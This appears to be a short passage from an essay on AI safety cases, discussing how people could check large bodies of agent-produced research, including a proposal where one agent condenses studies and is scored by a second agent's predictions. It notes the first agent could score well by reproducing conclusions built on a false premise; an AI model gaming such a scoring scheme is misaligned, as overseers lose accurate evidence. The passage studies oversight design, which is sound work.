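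Engineers who write safety cases sometimes draw a network of probabilities to show which pieces of evidence depend on one another. This helps with the dependencies somebody has noticed. Developers could also rely on fewer studies, but if an agent picks the most important ones, the developers have to trust its choice.

Bowkis and colleagues propose instead that an agent should produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the first would score higher the more accurate those predictions were. People could then examine a handful of studies closely instead of skimming thousands. However, if the original research rests on a false premise, the first agent could score well by producing studies that repeat the mistaken conclusions. People would have more time to find the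 premise, but they would still have to think of questioning it.
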